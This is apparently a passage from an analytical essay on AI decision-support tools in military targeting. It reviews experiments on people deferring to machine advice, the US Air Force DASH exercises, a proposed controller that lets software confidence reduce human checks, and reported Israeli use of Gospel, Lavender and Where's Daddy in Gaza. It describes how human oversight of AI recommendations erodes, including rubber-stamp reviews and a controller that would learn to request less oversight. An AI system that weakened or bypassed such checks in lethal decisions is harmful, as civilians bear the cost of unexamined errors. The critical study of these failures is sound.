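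It would be safer to hold back every site with an old record until an analyst has looked at a recent image. This is ordinary target vetting, and it takes time that a small cell may not have. At ten minutes per site, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or more than eight hours for a cell of twenty people. Software could shorten this by comparing old and new images and flagging changes, such as a parade ground that has become a playground. An analyst would still have to review the flagged changes before anyone assigned an aircraft.

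## Experiments on machine advice about targets and actions

Someone reviewing a ranked list of targets must disagree with the software to catch an error, such as a clinic listed as a barracks. Researchers have tested how readily people do this by asking them to judge a simulated target, showing them a machine's answer and letting them change their own. Many people gave up correct answers when the machine's answer was different, though future army officers seem to do better than civilians. In separate exercises, the US Air Force tested software that proposes what to do about a target. The software was far faster than people, but some of its plans would not have worked.

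Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People trust software too little and reject its advice even though it has the better record. For example, an operator might dismiss a correct warning that there is a school next to the target.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion. It describes Aegis as correctly identifying Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew as rejecting that identification. This overstates Aegis's role, since the crew classified the aircraft themselves and seem to have overlooked the system's data rather than rejected it.

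### Random advice about whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people in a laboratory to act as drone operators. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

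The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants in half of the trials, regardless of whether they were right.

Participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, but only 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%. If their first answers were equally accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed, these figures imply that for every 100 disagreements, they changed about 38 right answers to wrong ones and only 20 wrong answers to right ones.

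The robot also influenced the decision to fire. After a disagreement with the robot, 61.9% of participants' final decisions went against their own first identification, meaning they fired at a place they had first called civilian or spared one they had first called hostile. They were more willing to abandon an "enemy" identification than a "civilian" one, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

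A second experiment, conducted online with 423 people, compared the humanoid with a talking machine without human features and a machine that only displayed text. Participants changed their identification after 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text display. Military software usually looks more like the text display, so the lack of a face would probably protect its users very little. Across all three versions, accuracy after a disagreement fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

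Some of this deference was reasonable. On average, participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers. Nobody told them how accurate the robot was, and they never learned whether their answers were right. Someone who doubts her memory may sensibly listen to a machine she thinks can process images.

It would also have been hard to notice that the advice was random. Suppose a good robot is right 90% of the time, the participant is right 72% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

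0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.324

That is about 4 disagreements in 12 trials, compared with 6 for the random robot. Hardly anyone could tell the two apart from so few trials. The experiment shows how readily people defer to a machine of unknown accuracy, but not whether they would keep deferring after seeing its mistakes. Operators in a war may not see those mistakes either, because they often don't find out what they hit.

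Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. An earlier study found that such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. But participants in the drone task had as much time as they wanted to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. An independent first answer probably needs other support, such as a second image or a record of how often the software has been wrong.

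### Practice, knowledge and military training

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a different task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

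Participants changed 23% of their answers. This is a share of all answers, including those the advice agreed with. Random advice should disagree about half the time, so if nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, participants changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements. That is closer to the rate in the drone experiments, but still lower.

Practice may explain part of the difference. Participants first identified five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right. Those who got all five wrong later changed more than 25% of their answers on the algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. People who had seen some evidence of their own skill had a better reason to resist the advice. But most had little skill to rely on, as the average score was 2.65 out of five, hardly better than guessing.

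The description of the adviser mattered too. Half of the advice came from an algorithm or analyst that had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training", and half from one still in testing. People changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although its advice was no more accurate. A military that tells operators its software is well tested should expect them to question it less, so it should make that claim only if it is true.

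Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI. They estimate that people with the least background in AI changed 20% of their answers on an algorithm's advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. In their view, a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI until they learn enough to understand its limits.

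This is plausible, but a change of answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people also rests on few participants, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions fully correctly. Better evidence comes from people who did badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes that Horowitz and Kahn scored were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped people decide when to follow the advice.

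None of these experiments tested military personnel as a group. Kahn and colleagues came closer in May 2025, when they gave the same aircraft task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these respondents with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey.

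Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets were less prone than civilians to misjudge the advice and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. There had been good arguments for expecting either result. Officers under pressure to act quickly might rely on software more than civilians do, and many lack the technical knowledge to see its limits. But West Point teaches cadets about AI, and they expect to use such tools in combat.

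This is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. West Point selects its students, and those who volunteered may have been unusually interested. The public had also taken the survey at least 22 months earlier, since Horowitz and Kahn had published the results by June 2023, and many people learned a lot about chatbots' mistakes in between. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey is also in a quite different situation from an officer on a night shift.

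| Experiment | Participants | Military personnel? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 135 from a university sample | Not selected for military expertise | Changed 58.3% of identifications after disagreement |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 423 | Not selected for military expertise | Changed 67.3% after disagreement |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | No, the general public | Changed 23% of answers after any advice |
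| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, compared with 702 members of the public | Cadets, not experienced officers | Cadets judged the advice better |

People seem warier when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some participants who agreed with the machine still refused to give it credit. Written comments may make people look more independent than they are, since few would admit to following a computer blindly. But a machine can affect a moral decision without giving moral advice. Holbrook and colleagues' robot commented only on whether a place held enemies or civilians, and its comments changed who survived in the simulation.

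Better software will not necessarily make people check more carefully. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

More accurate software can make its operator less alert, which matters most if the software's accuracy later drops. Suppose software is right about 90 targets in 100 and an alert operator catches half of its mistakes, so five wrong targets get through. Improved software is right about 98, but the operator has relaxed and catches only one mistake in ten, so 1.8 get through on average. The improvement is still worth having. But if unfamiliar terrain then cuts the software's accuracy to 60%, the relaxed operator lets through 36 wrong targets in 100, while the alert one would have let through 20.

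### The Air Force's planning exercises

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of US Air Force exercises in which software companies build planning tools and trained military personnel try them in simulated battles. The first three exercises, all in 2025, covered different parts of the same job.

| Exercise | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Share of plans judged workable |
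|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times as fast; three times as many valid solutions | No percentage published; errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, summer | Choose a weapon for each target | About 16 minutes, 3 plans | About 8 seconds, 10 plans | About 70% for one company's software |
| DASH 3, September | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best software, 48% for people |

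In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). This is a sensible design, but the crews had just practiced when they used the software, so some of the sevenfold gain in speed may have come from practice. Starting half of the crews with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

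*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the Department of War's enthusiastic account of DASH 2, reported that software generated 30 times as many options as people alone and was about as accurate. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the exercise, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that clouds would block its view. He thought that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

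Both accounts can be true, because software that is as accurate as people but produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many bad ones. Claude gave a much smaller ratio, ten plans to three, perhaps because he was describing a single problem or a different tool.

Col. John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the exercises, told DefenseScoop that a single fix would have raised the share of one company's recommendations that were valid from about 70% to more than 90%. The software reached about 70% in the exercise, but the higher figure is a prediction.

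How much time this saves depends on how people use the plans. If a planner needs two minutes to check each one, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than people needed to write three themselves. But a planner could stop at the first good plan. If each has a 70% chance of being workable, finding one takes about 1.4 checks on average (1 ÷ 0.7), or less than three minutes. The software would then save a lot of time, provided the planner checks the plans rather than accepting the one at the top of the list.

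*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in DASH 3, evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people. The tools came from six companies and one Air Force team, and the participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained much of the gap between the AI tools and the human planners. The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents, and many forgot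 details under pressure, which Ohlund said the computer does not do.

The company with the winning tool had also put all the briefing data into a form its software could use. That is a fair advantage if staff can do the same in a war, but the planning time of under a minute doesn't include this work. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the general performance of people. Neither account gives the other tools' scores, so a buyer cannot tell whether 97% was typical or exceptional.

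Weather is an even more serious gap. According to Henley, DASH 3 did not fully simulate it. Staff introduced some of its effects by hand, such as delays and closed airfields. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 was a weapon that could not see through clouds. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the software had learned to avoid this mistake.

The result is still impressive, because the unfamiliar problems and stress that hurt people in the exercise also occur in a real war. Software that keeps track of every missile's range and every aircraft's fuel would help a tired planner. But Ohlund did not present it as a replacement for planners. He said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action was just one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces could carry out.

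Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Breaking Defense notes that a well-known way to prevent them is to tie a model to a clearly defined set of human-verified data. In a war, however, intelligence reports contradict one another, and nobody has verified them all.

A tactically valid plan can still be unlawful. An attack on a fuel depot might use the right aircraft and bomb but cause far too much harm to the hospital next door. The DASH 1 tools were supposed to take the rules of engagement into account, but the published results don't show how often any tool proposed an attack that the rules or the law would forbid. Testers could measure this by placing protected sites among the possible targets and counting how often the software proposed striking them.

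Experiments on machine advice matter more as military tools take on more tasks, because a model that summarizes reports well may still be bad at choosing targets. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe demonstrations in which a single language model identifies enemy units, analyzes intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone. They worry that a chat window makes such a system seem like a companion and encourages people to use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

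Participants in the exercises came to trust the software more. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who began as a skeptic, called some of its outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her attitude seems healthy, since she noticed that they were incomplete. Trust can also be too low. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. The published DASH results don't include how often operators approved a bad plan or rejected a good one, so they can't establish whether the operators' trust was justified.

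A later exercise, under a crew leader from the Space Force, changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes participants who were pleased with it but doesn't report how long planning took, how many plans were produced or what share were judged workable.

### A controller that decides what people check

If software produces thousands of possible targets, people can't examine each one at every stage without creating a long queue. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes using the software's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk to decide which stages a person must verify.

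The commander sets the tolerance with a control like a dimmer switch. He might lower it in a city full of civilians and raise it when the enemy is about to overrun his troops in open country. For each target, a controller combines this setting with the recognizer's confidence and chooses one of three levels of oversight.

- **Maximum:** a person verifies the software's output at every stage.
- **Moderate:** the software proceeds by itself unless its confidence or its estimate of unintended harm fails a strict threshold.
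- **Minimum:** the software handles everything up to the final approval.

A person always makes the final decision to fire.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method in which a number can belong partly to two categories. On a scale of 0 to 100, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". This gives four combinations of confidence and tolerance, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

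Every combination has a rule, which calls for minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) oversight. Moderate confidence with moderate tolerance calls for moderate oversight. Suppose the rules for the other three combinations call for minimum, moderate and maximum. The controller averages them:

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5

A result below 0.25 means minimum oversight and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate oversight. The averaging avoids sudden jumps, whereas with a fixed cutoff at 70, nearly identical scores of 69 and 71 would get completely different treatment.

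The confidence score is the weak point. Lowrance and colleagues treat it as the probability that the label is correct, but recognizers can give very high scores to objects they were not trained on. If the software mislabels a farmer's truck with a confidence of 95 and the commander has set a high tolerance, the controller sets oversight to the minimum, which removes the checks that might have caught the mistake.

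Moderate oversight wouldn't necessarily help, because the same confidence score determines whether the system calls a person. A truck wrongly scored at 95 would pass that threshold too.

An experimental Air Force recognizer was 90% confident but right only about 25% of the time. If it flagged 100 objects, the controller passed them all, and the officer giving final approval caught half of the mistakes, 37 or 38 wrong targets would remain. The officer would also be relying on information that the software had gathered, with no earlier human check.

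Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that recognizers fail on unfamiliar images, such as those of partly hidden targets in winter when the software was trained on exposed targets in summer. They recommend retraining the software regularly and having analysts search some raw images without its help to find targets it missed. They also argue, fairly, that people make mistakes under pressure and that delay can get soldiers killed. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun has good reason to accept more risk.

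But that argument supports fewer checks only if the commander knows roughly how much risk he is accepting, and he can't know that if the confidence score is misleading.

Random audits would help detect inaccurate confidence scores. If the controller passes 1,000 targets with 90% confidence and analysts fully check a random 50, they should find about 5 mistakes if the confidence is accurate. If the recognizer is right only 25% of the time, they should find about 37, and the commander would know at once that something was badly wrong. Lowrance and colleagues designed the controller to accept more inputs, so it could also use a measure of how much the new image differs from the training images.

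Their idea that a future controller could learn how much oversight to request seems riskier. The controller would be rewarded or penalized depending on whether a person had to correct its past decisions. If people with automation bias let mistakes through, the controller would be rewarded for those mistakes and learn to request less oversight, leaving people even fewer chances to correct it.

Lowrance and colleagues describe a design for the controller and leave experiments to future work. A useful test would include a recognizer that gives high confidence scores to wrong identifications, because a controller that works with accurate scores could still fail with misleading ones.

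### From experiments to war

Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble how a military actually identifies threats. Neither the 58% nor the 67% estimates how often an officer would give in to real targeting software. The advice in their task and in Horowitz and Kahn's was no better than chance, and an army would presumably buy a more accurate system. With better advice, operators might be right to defer more often, but they might also become less watchful. A participant in the drone task made 12 decisions, while an operator may make hundreds in a shift. The operator also has colleagues and lawyers who can object, and a commander who wants results.

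The experiments show that asking a person to approve each target does not by itself make the approval a real check. Participants had the final say, knew the machine was fallible and had already reached their own answers, but many still changed their answers. The West Point study gives some support to the claim that trained officers would behave differently, but the claim still needs evidence from officers using real tools.

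The DASH exercises are limited in a different way, because evaluators can judge whether an aircraft has enough fuel or a missile enough range, but can't be sure how an enemy will respond. Probasco and colleagues compare this to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, where more data doesn't remove the uncertainty. They also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A plan that looks workable in the exercises, which the Air Force held in Las Vegas, could fail against an enemy who has moved his air defenses.

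*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) objects to assuming that "decision support" supports its users, since it can also weaken their role. Neither kind of experiment has settled which it does for trained staff. The psychologists measured whether people resisted bad advice, but they mostly tested civilians. The Air Force tested trained personnel, but it published figures on speed and the quality of plans, not on how well people caught mistakes.

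A future DASH exercise could measure whether operators miss more faulty plans when they are rushed or when the software has recently made no mistakes. The organizers could plant 20 faulty plans among 100, including some with old intelligence or a protected building near the target, and count how many of the 20 the operators approve when they have two minutes per plan and when they have twenty seconds. They could then repeat the test after a week in which the software had made no mistakes.

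## Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

The Israeli military has reportedly used three software tools in its war in Gaza to help choose what and whom to bomb. Gospel proposes buildings to strike. Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy sends an alert when a listed person arrives home. The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240 on October 7, 2023. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, according to Ben Daniel's (2026) *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*.

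Most of what the public knows about how these tools work comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its partner Local Call. The magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirms that Gospel and Lavender exist but denies that they select targets.

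### From objects in images to people in data

A radar recognizer looks for the pattern of echoes that a tank produces. Membership in an armed group has no such pattern, so software can only infer it from records of how people behave and whom they contact.

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it information about known members of two armed groups, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics these people shared, searched for them in everyone else, and gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

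The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book but did not name Lavender. His examples of incriminating features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

Such features can become weaker evidence once a war starts. Suppose that in peacetime 60% of militants and 5% of other people have recently changed phones. A recent change is then 12 times as common among militants, so it is useful evidence. When the bombing begins, people lose their phones or give them to relatives, and the shares rise to 80% and 50%. A recent change is now only 1.6 times as common among militants, but software trained on peacetime data would still treat it as a strong sign.

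These numbers are invented, and Lavender's real features and weights are secret. But one of the officers said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. Radar recognizers have a similar problem on unfamiliar ground, but here the war itself changes the conditions the model faces.

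### How the three tools fit together

Gospel covers buildings and infrastructure. The military says it combines data from separate databases and suggests which physical objects an analyst should research. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day, which would be a 730-fold increase. In a 2022 speech cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, he said that Israel produced as many targets in a month as it previously had in a year, a 12-fold increase. Both statements indicate that output grew quickly, but they may describe different things, so the size of the increase is unclear.

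Lavender also performs recognition, by classifying people as militants or not. Where's Daddy adds tracking. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that it appears to take lists of people from other systems and follow them by their phones' locations. Its alerts also suggest action, because they indicate when and where to strike. All three tools are decision-support systems, because none of them releases a weapon.

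A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that staff put the marked people into automated systems, and that as soon as one of them was at home, "he immediately became a target". According to B., the air force bombed the houses at 5 a.m.

The tracking has its own data association problem, which is deciding which phone belongs to which person. Where's Daddy could follow a phone correctly and still lead to the wrong man. B. said a common error occurred when the target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a random man, whom the air force then bombed at home with his family. In other cases the air force bombed a house when the marked man was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. +972 Magazine also reports that separate software miscounted the civilians in each home.

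### What the officers said

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill someone at home had to cross-check the evidence that the target was a senior Hamas member, get his address and find out when he was there. This was feasible for a few dozen commanders. After October 7, the officers said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, which meant tens of thousands of people.

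About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For supposed junior members, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, which an officer could judge by listening to a voice.

| Claim | Who told +972 | The military's position |
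|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists |
| About 10% of them were marked wrongly | B. and other officers | Analysts must verify every target |
| Review took about 20 seconds each | B., about his own work | Every target needs an independent examination |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior member | Two officers | Staff assess each strike individually |

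B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check he described could only catch an error if a woman had the phone. It couldn't catch the error he called common, since a target's son or brother is also male.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing everyone on the list would take little time:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

One person could do that in 26 eight-hour days, and ten people could do it in under three. If each review took 20 minutes instead, 60 analysts would need about 26 days, which is a lot of staff time but not impossible for an army at war.

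B. also said he reviewed dozens of targets a day. Even 60 reviews would have taken him only 20 minutes, so unless other duties filled his shift, he had time to look longer. The officers attributed the short reviews to pressure from above and a belief that junior militants weren't worth the effort. B. recalled his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another officer defended relying on the software, saying that there is no time in war to build a case against every target and that he was willing to accept the software's margin of error.

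An error rate of 10% would mean that roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. If the sample contained 300 people chosen at random, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 7% to 13% because of chance alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The army also did not necessarily attack everyone who was marked.

Software of ordinary accuracy could wrongly mark 3,700 people in Gaza. About 2.27 million people there should not have been marked, so 3,700 errors would affect about one in every 600 of them.

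The allowances for civilian deaths were upper limits, not averages. The officers said the army several times authorized killing more than 100 civilians to kill a battalion or brigade commander. It also preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, because precision bombs were expensive and scarce. The officers said that in previous wars the army had allowed no civilian deaths when killing low-ranking militants.

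### Who counts as a member

The error rate depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the test of several hundred people as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere takes the result to mean that 10% of the people marked were not in its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could work for Hamas without being a fighter.

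The error rate for the same list depends on who counts as a member of Hamas. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, of whom 750 are fighters, 150 are police officers and civil defense workers, and 100 have no connection to Hamas. The error rate is 10% if everyone who works for Hamas counts as a member, and 25% if only fighters count. On a list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 or 9,250 people wrongly marked.

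The officers said this ambiguity was a problem. One asked whether the term "Hamas operative" covered someone who helped the group without a salary, or someone who had left it. B. said that at times the army defined an operative more broadly, and the machine then flagged civil defense workers and police officers.

The loose definition also affected the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained this way learns to flag people who communicate like civil servants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted those people as correct identifications, and the 90% accuracy figure would partly measure how well Lavender reproduced the army's labels.

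Moving the threshold also changes the error rate. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 95% of them are militants, while a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of whom 75% are militants. The number of people wrongly marked would rise from 500 to 3,000, and the error rate from 5% to 15%. According to B., the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets. The 90% figure from the hand check would not apply on those days unless someone had repeated the check, which the officers did not mention.

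### The military's reply

The IDF (2024) calls the claims about its tools "completely false". Its published account, updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organizes existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people forces may attack. According to the account, Gospel only makes suggestions, each of which an analyst must examine independently and an authorized intelligence officer must approve. A different person, an operational commander, then decides whether to strike after considering the expected harm to civilians. The account does not mention Where's Daddy.

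The military's account mainly describes rules, while the officers described what people did, so in some places the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An army can require an independent examination and still tolerate one that lasts 20 seconds. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) tries to reconcile the accounts in a similar way. As Nadibaidze and colleagues summarize it, the military may have intended Lavender for looking up persons of interest, but staff may have used it to validate targets.

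That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't resolve every discrepancy. The officers said the army formally approved the use of Lavender's lists, which contradicts the military's account. The standing allowance they described, of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior member, would also violate the military's stated procedures, which forbid judging civilian harm by category. Either the officers are wrong about the allowance or the army departed from its own procedures.

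UPI (2024) points out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so what the military calls a database of supposed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets.

The military has said it wants Gospel's recommendations to match analysts' identifications completely. A high match rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the analysts defer to it, as many participants in experiments on machine advice did. To tell the two apart, analysts would have to record their own identification before seeing Gospel's recommendation.

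### What others have confirmed

The Israeli military has confirmed Gospel's existence and general purpose. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military wrote on November 2, 2023 that its targeting directorate was using the system to produce targets rapidly.

The best evidence that Lavender-like software scores people also comes from the military. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI center, "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by how closely they resemble known militants. He said his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that the army first used the system in the May 2021 fighting in Gaza. He did not call it Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions. But a tool that ranks people by likeness is more than a lookup database. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that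 he was also quoted that same month describing a tool that locates people from a list in seconds instead of hundreds of hours, which sounds much like Where's Daddy.

According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post's own later investigation found that senior officers had argued over the quality of intelligence from AI and whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. This supports the officers' general complaint, though not their figures. The Guardian's original coverage adds less independent support because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted.

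In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary, *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on condition of anonymity (+972 Magazine, *‘NAZA’*, 2026). The film presents mass civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026). One witness says "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", meaning 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike (The National, 2026).

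That matches the allowance in the 2024 report. But Abraham worked on both the report and the film, and +972 had already published some of the film's testimonies, so the witness could be one of the officers who spoke for the report. More people have now spoken, but mostly to Abraham.

Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe, and argues that the film presents a system for minimizing casualties as deliberate mass killing.

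He has a point about the counting, since an army that wants to limit civilian deaths has to estimate them before it strikes. The existence of a "Naza" figure therefore doesn't prove bad intent. But the number of deaths it permits matters, and a limit of 20 for a low-ranking militant would be hard to describe as a safeguard. His doubt about the witnesses is also reasonable in principle, because outsiders can't check what an anonymous officer was in a position to know. That doubt is weaker when an officer describes his own work, as B. did with the 20-second review.

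The figures of 37,000 people and a 10% error rate still depend on the accounts of officers who spoke to +972. The military could let others check them by releasing the number of people marked, the threshold used and the results of its manual check, without naming anyone.

### The software and the rules

Suppose the army bombs 100 homes, each strike kills the marked man and four civilian relatives, and Lavender misidentified 10 of the men. The strikes then kill 410 civilians. Perfect identification would have spared the 50 people in those 10 homes, while a rule against bombing junior members at home would have spared all 400 relatives, including the families of men Lavender identified correctly.

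The case for emphasizing the rules is that commanders decided to target junior members, to strike them at home, to use unguided bombs and to accept a certain number of civilian deaths. Abraham, who revealed Lavender, takes this view. He told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that his work focuses on "the decisions that are taken high up". Some of the software's errors are also attributable to commanders, who knew of the 10% error rate and accepted it.

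The early pace of the bombing and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attitude to it also suggest that Israel might have bombed heavily even without the software. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck, and Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi replied that his staff had not approved that many. Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. The army was then striking about 750 targets a day, well before it approved the general use of Lavender's lists.

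But Halevi's answer also supports the opposite emphasis, because it shows that the supply of targets limited how much the army could attack. By day 35, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. An Israeli colonel quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues said that AI had for the first time let the army assemble new targets faster than it could attack them. If analysts working by hand had prepared only 10 of the 100 homes in the example as targets, about 41 civilians would have died instead of 410, under the same rules. Ben Daniel argues on this basis that leaders supplied the intent and AI the means. He adds that assessing each attack separately, as is done under the laws of war, can miss the total harm.

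Others attribute the harm to the software's design. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, argues that Lavender itself violates international humanitarian law. The phrase "pre-programmed" fits Where's Daddy particularly well, because the system sends an alert when a man reaches his family's house, which turns a policy of bombing homes into a routine. One officer told +972, "The system is built to look for them in these situations."

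Software can also change how people feel about their part in a killing. Wood and colleagues worry that recommendation systems let people hand over the morally weighty decision of who might die. B. saw this as partly an advantage. Everyone around him had lost people on October 7, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Relying on the machine may well make targeting less vengeful, but only if its users don't lower its threshold to get more targets.

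The rules seem to explain most of the deaths among relatives, and the software seems to explain much of the speed at which the army could apply those rules. The military says a commander approves every strike, so by its own account commanders are responsible for the strikes. It is harder to hold them responsible for the training data, because a commander who saw a high score could not tell that developers had trained Lavender to treat civil defense workers as militants.

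## The strike on the school in Minab in February 2026

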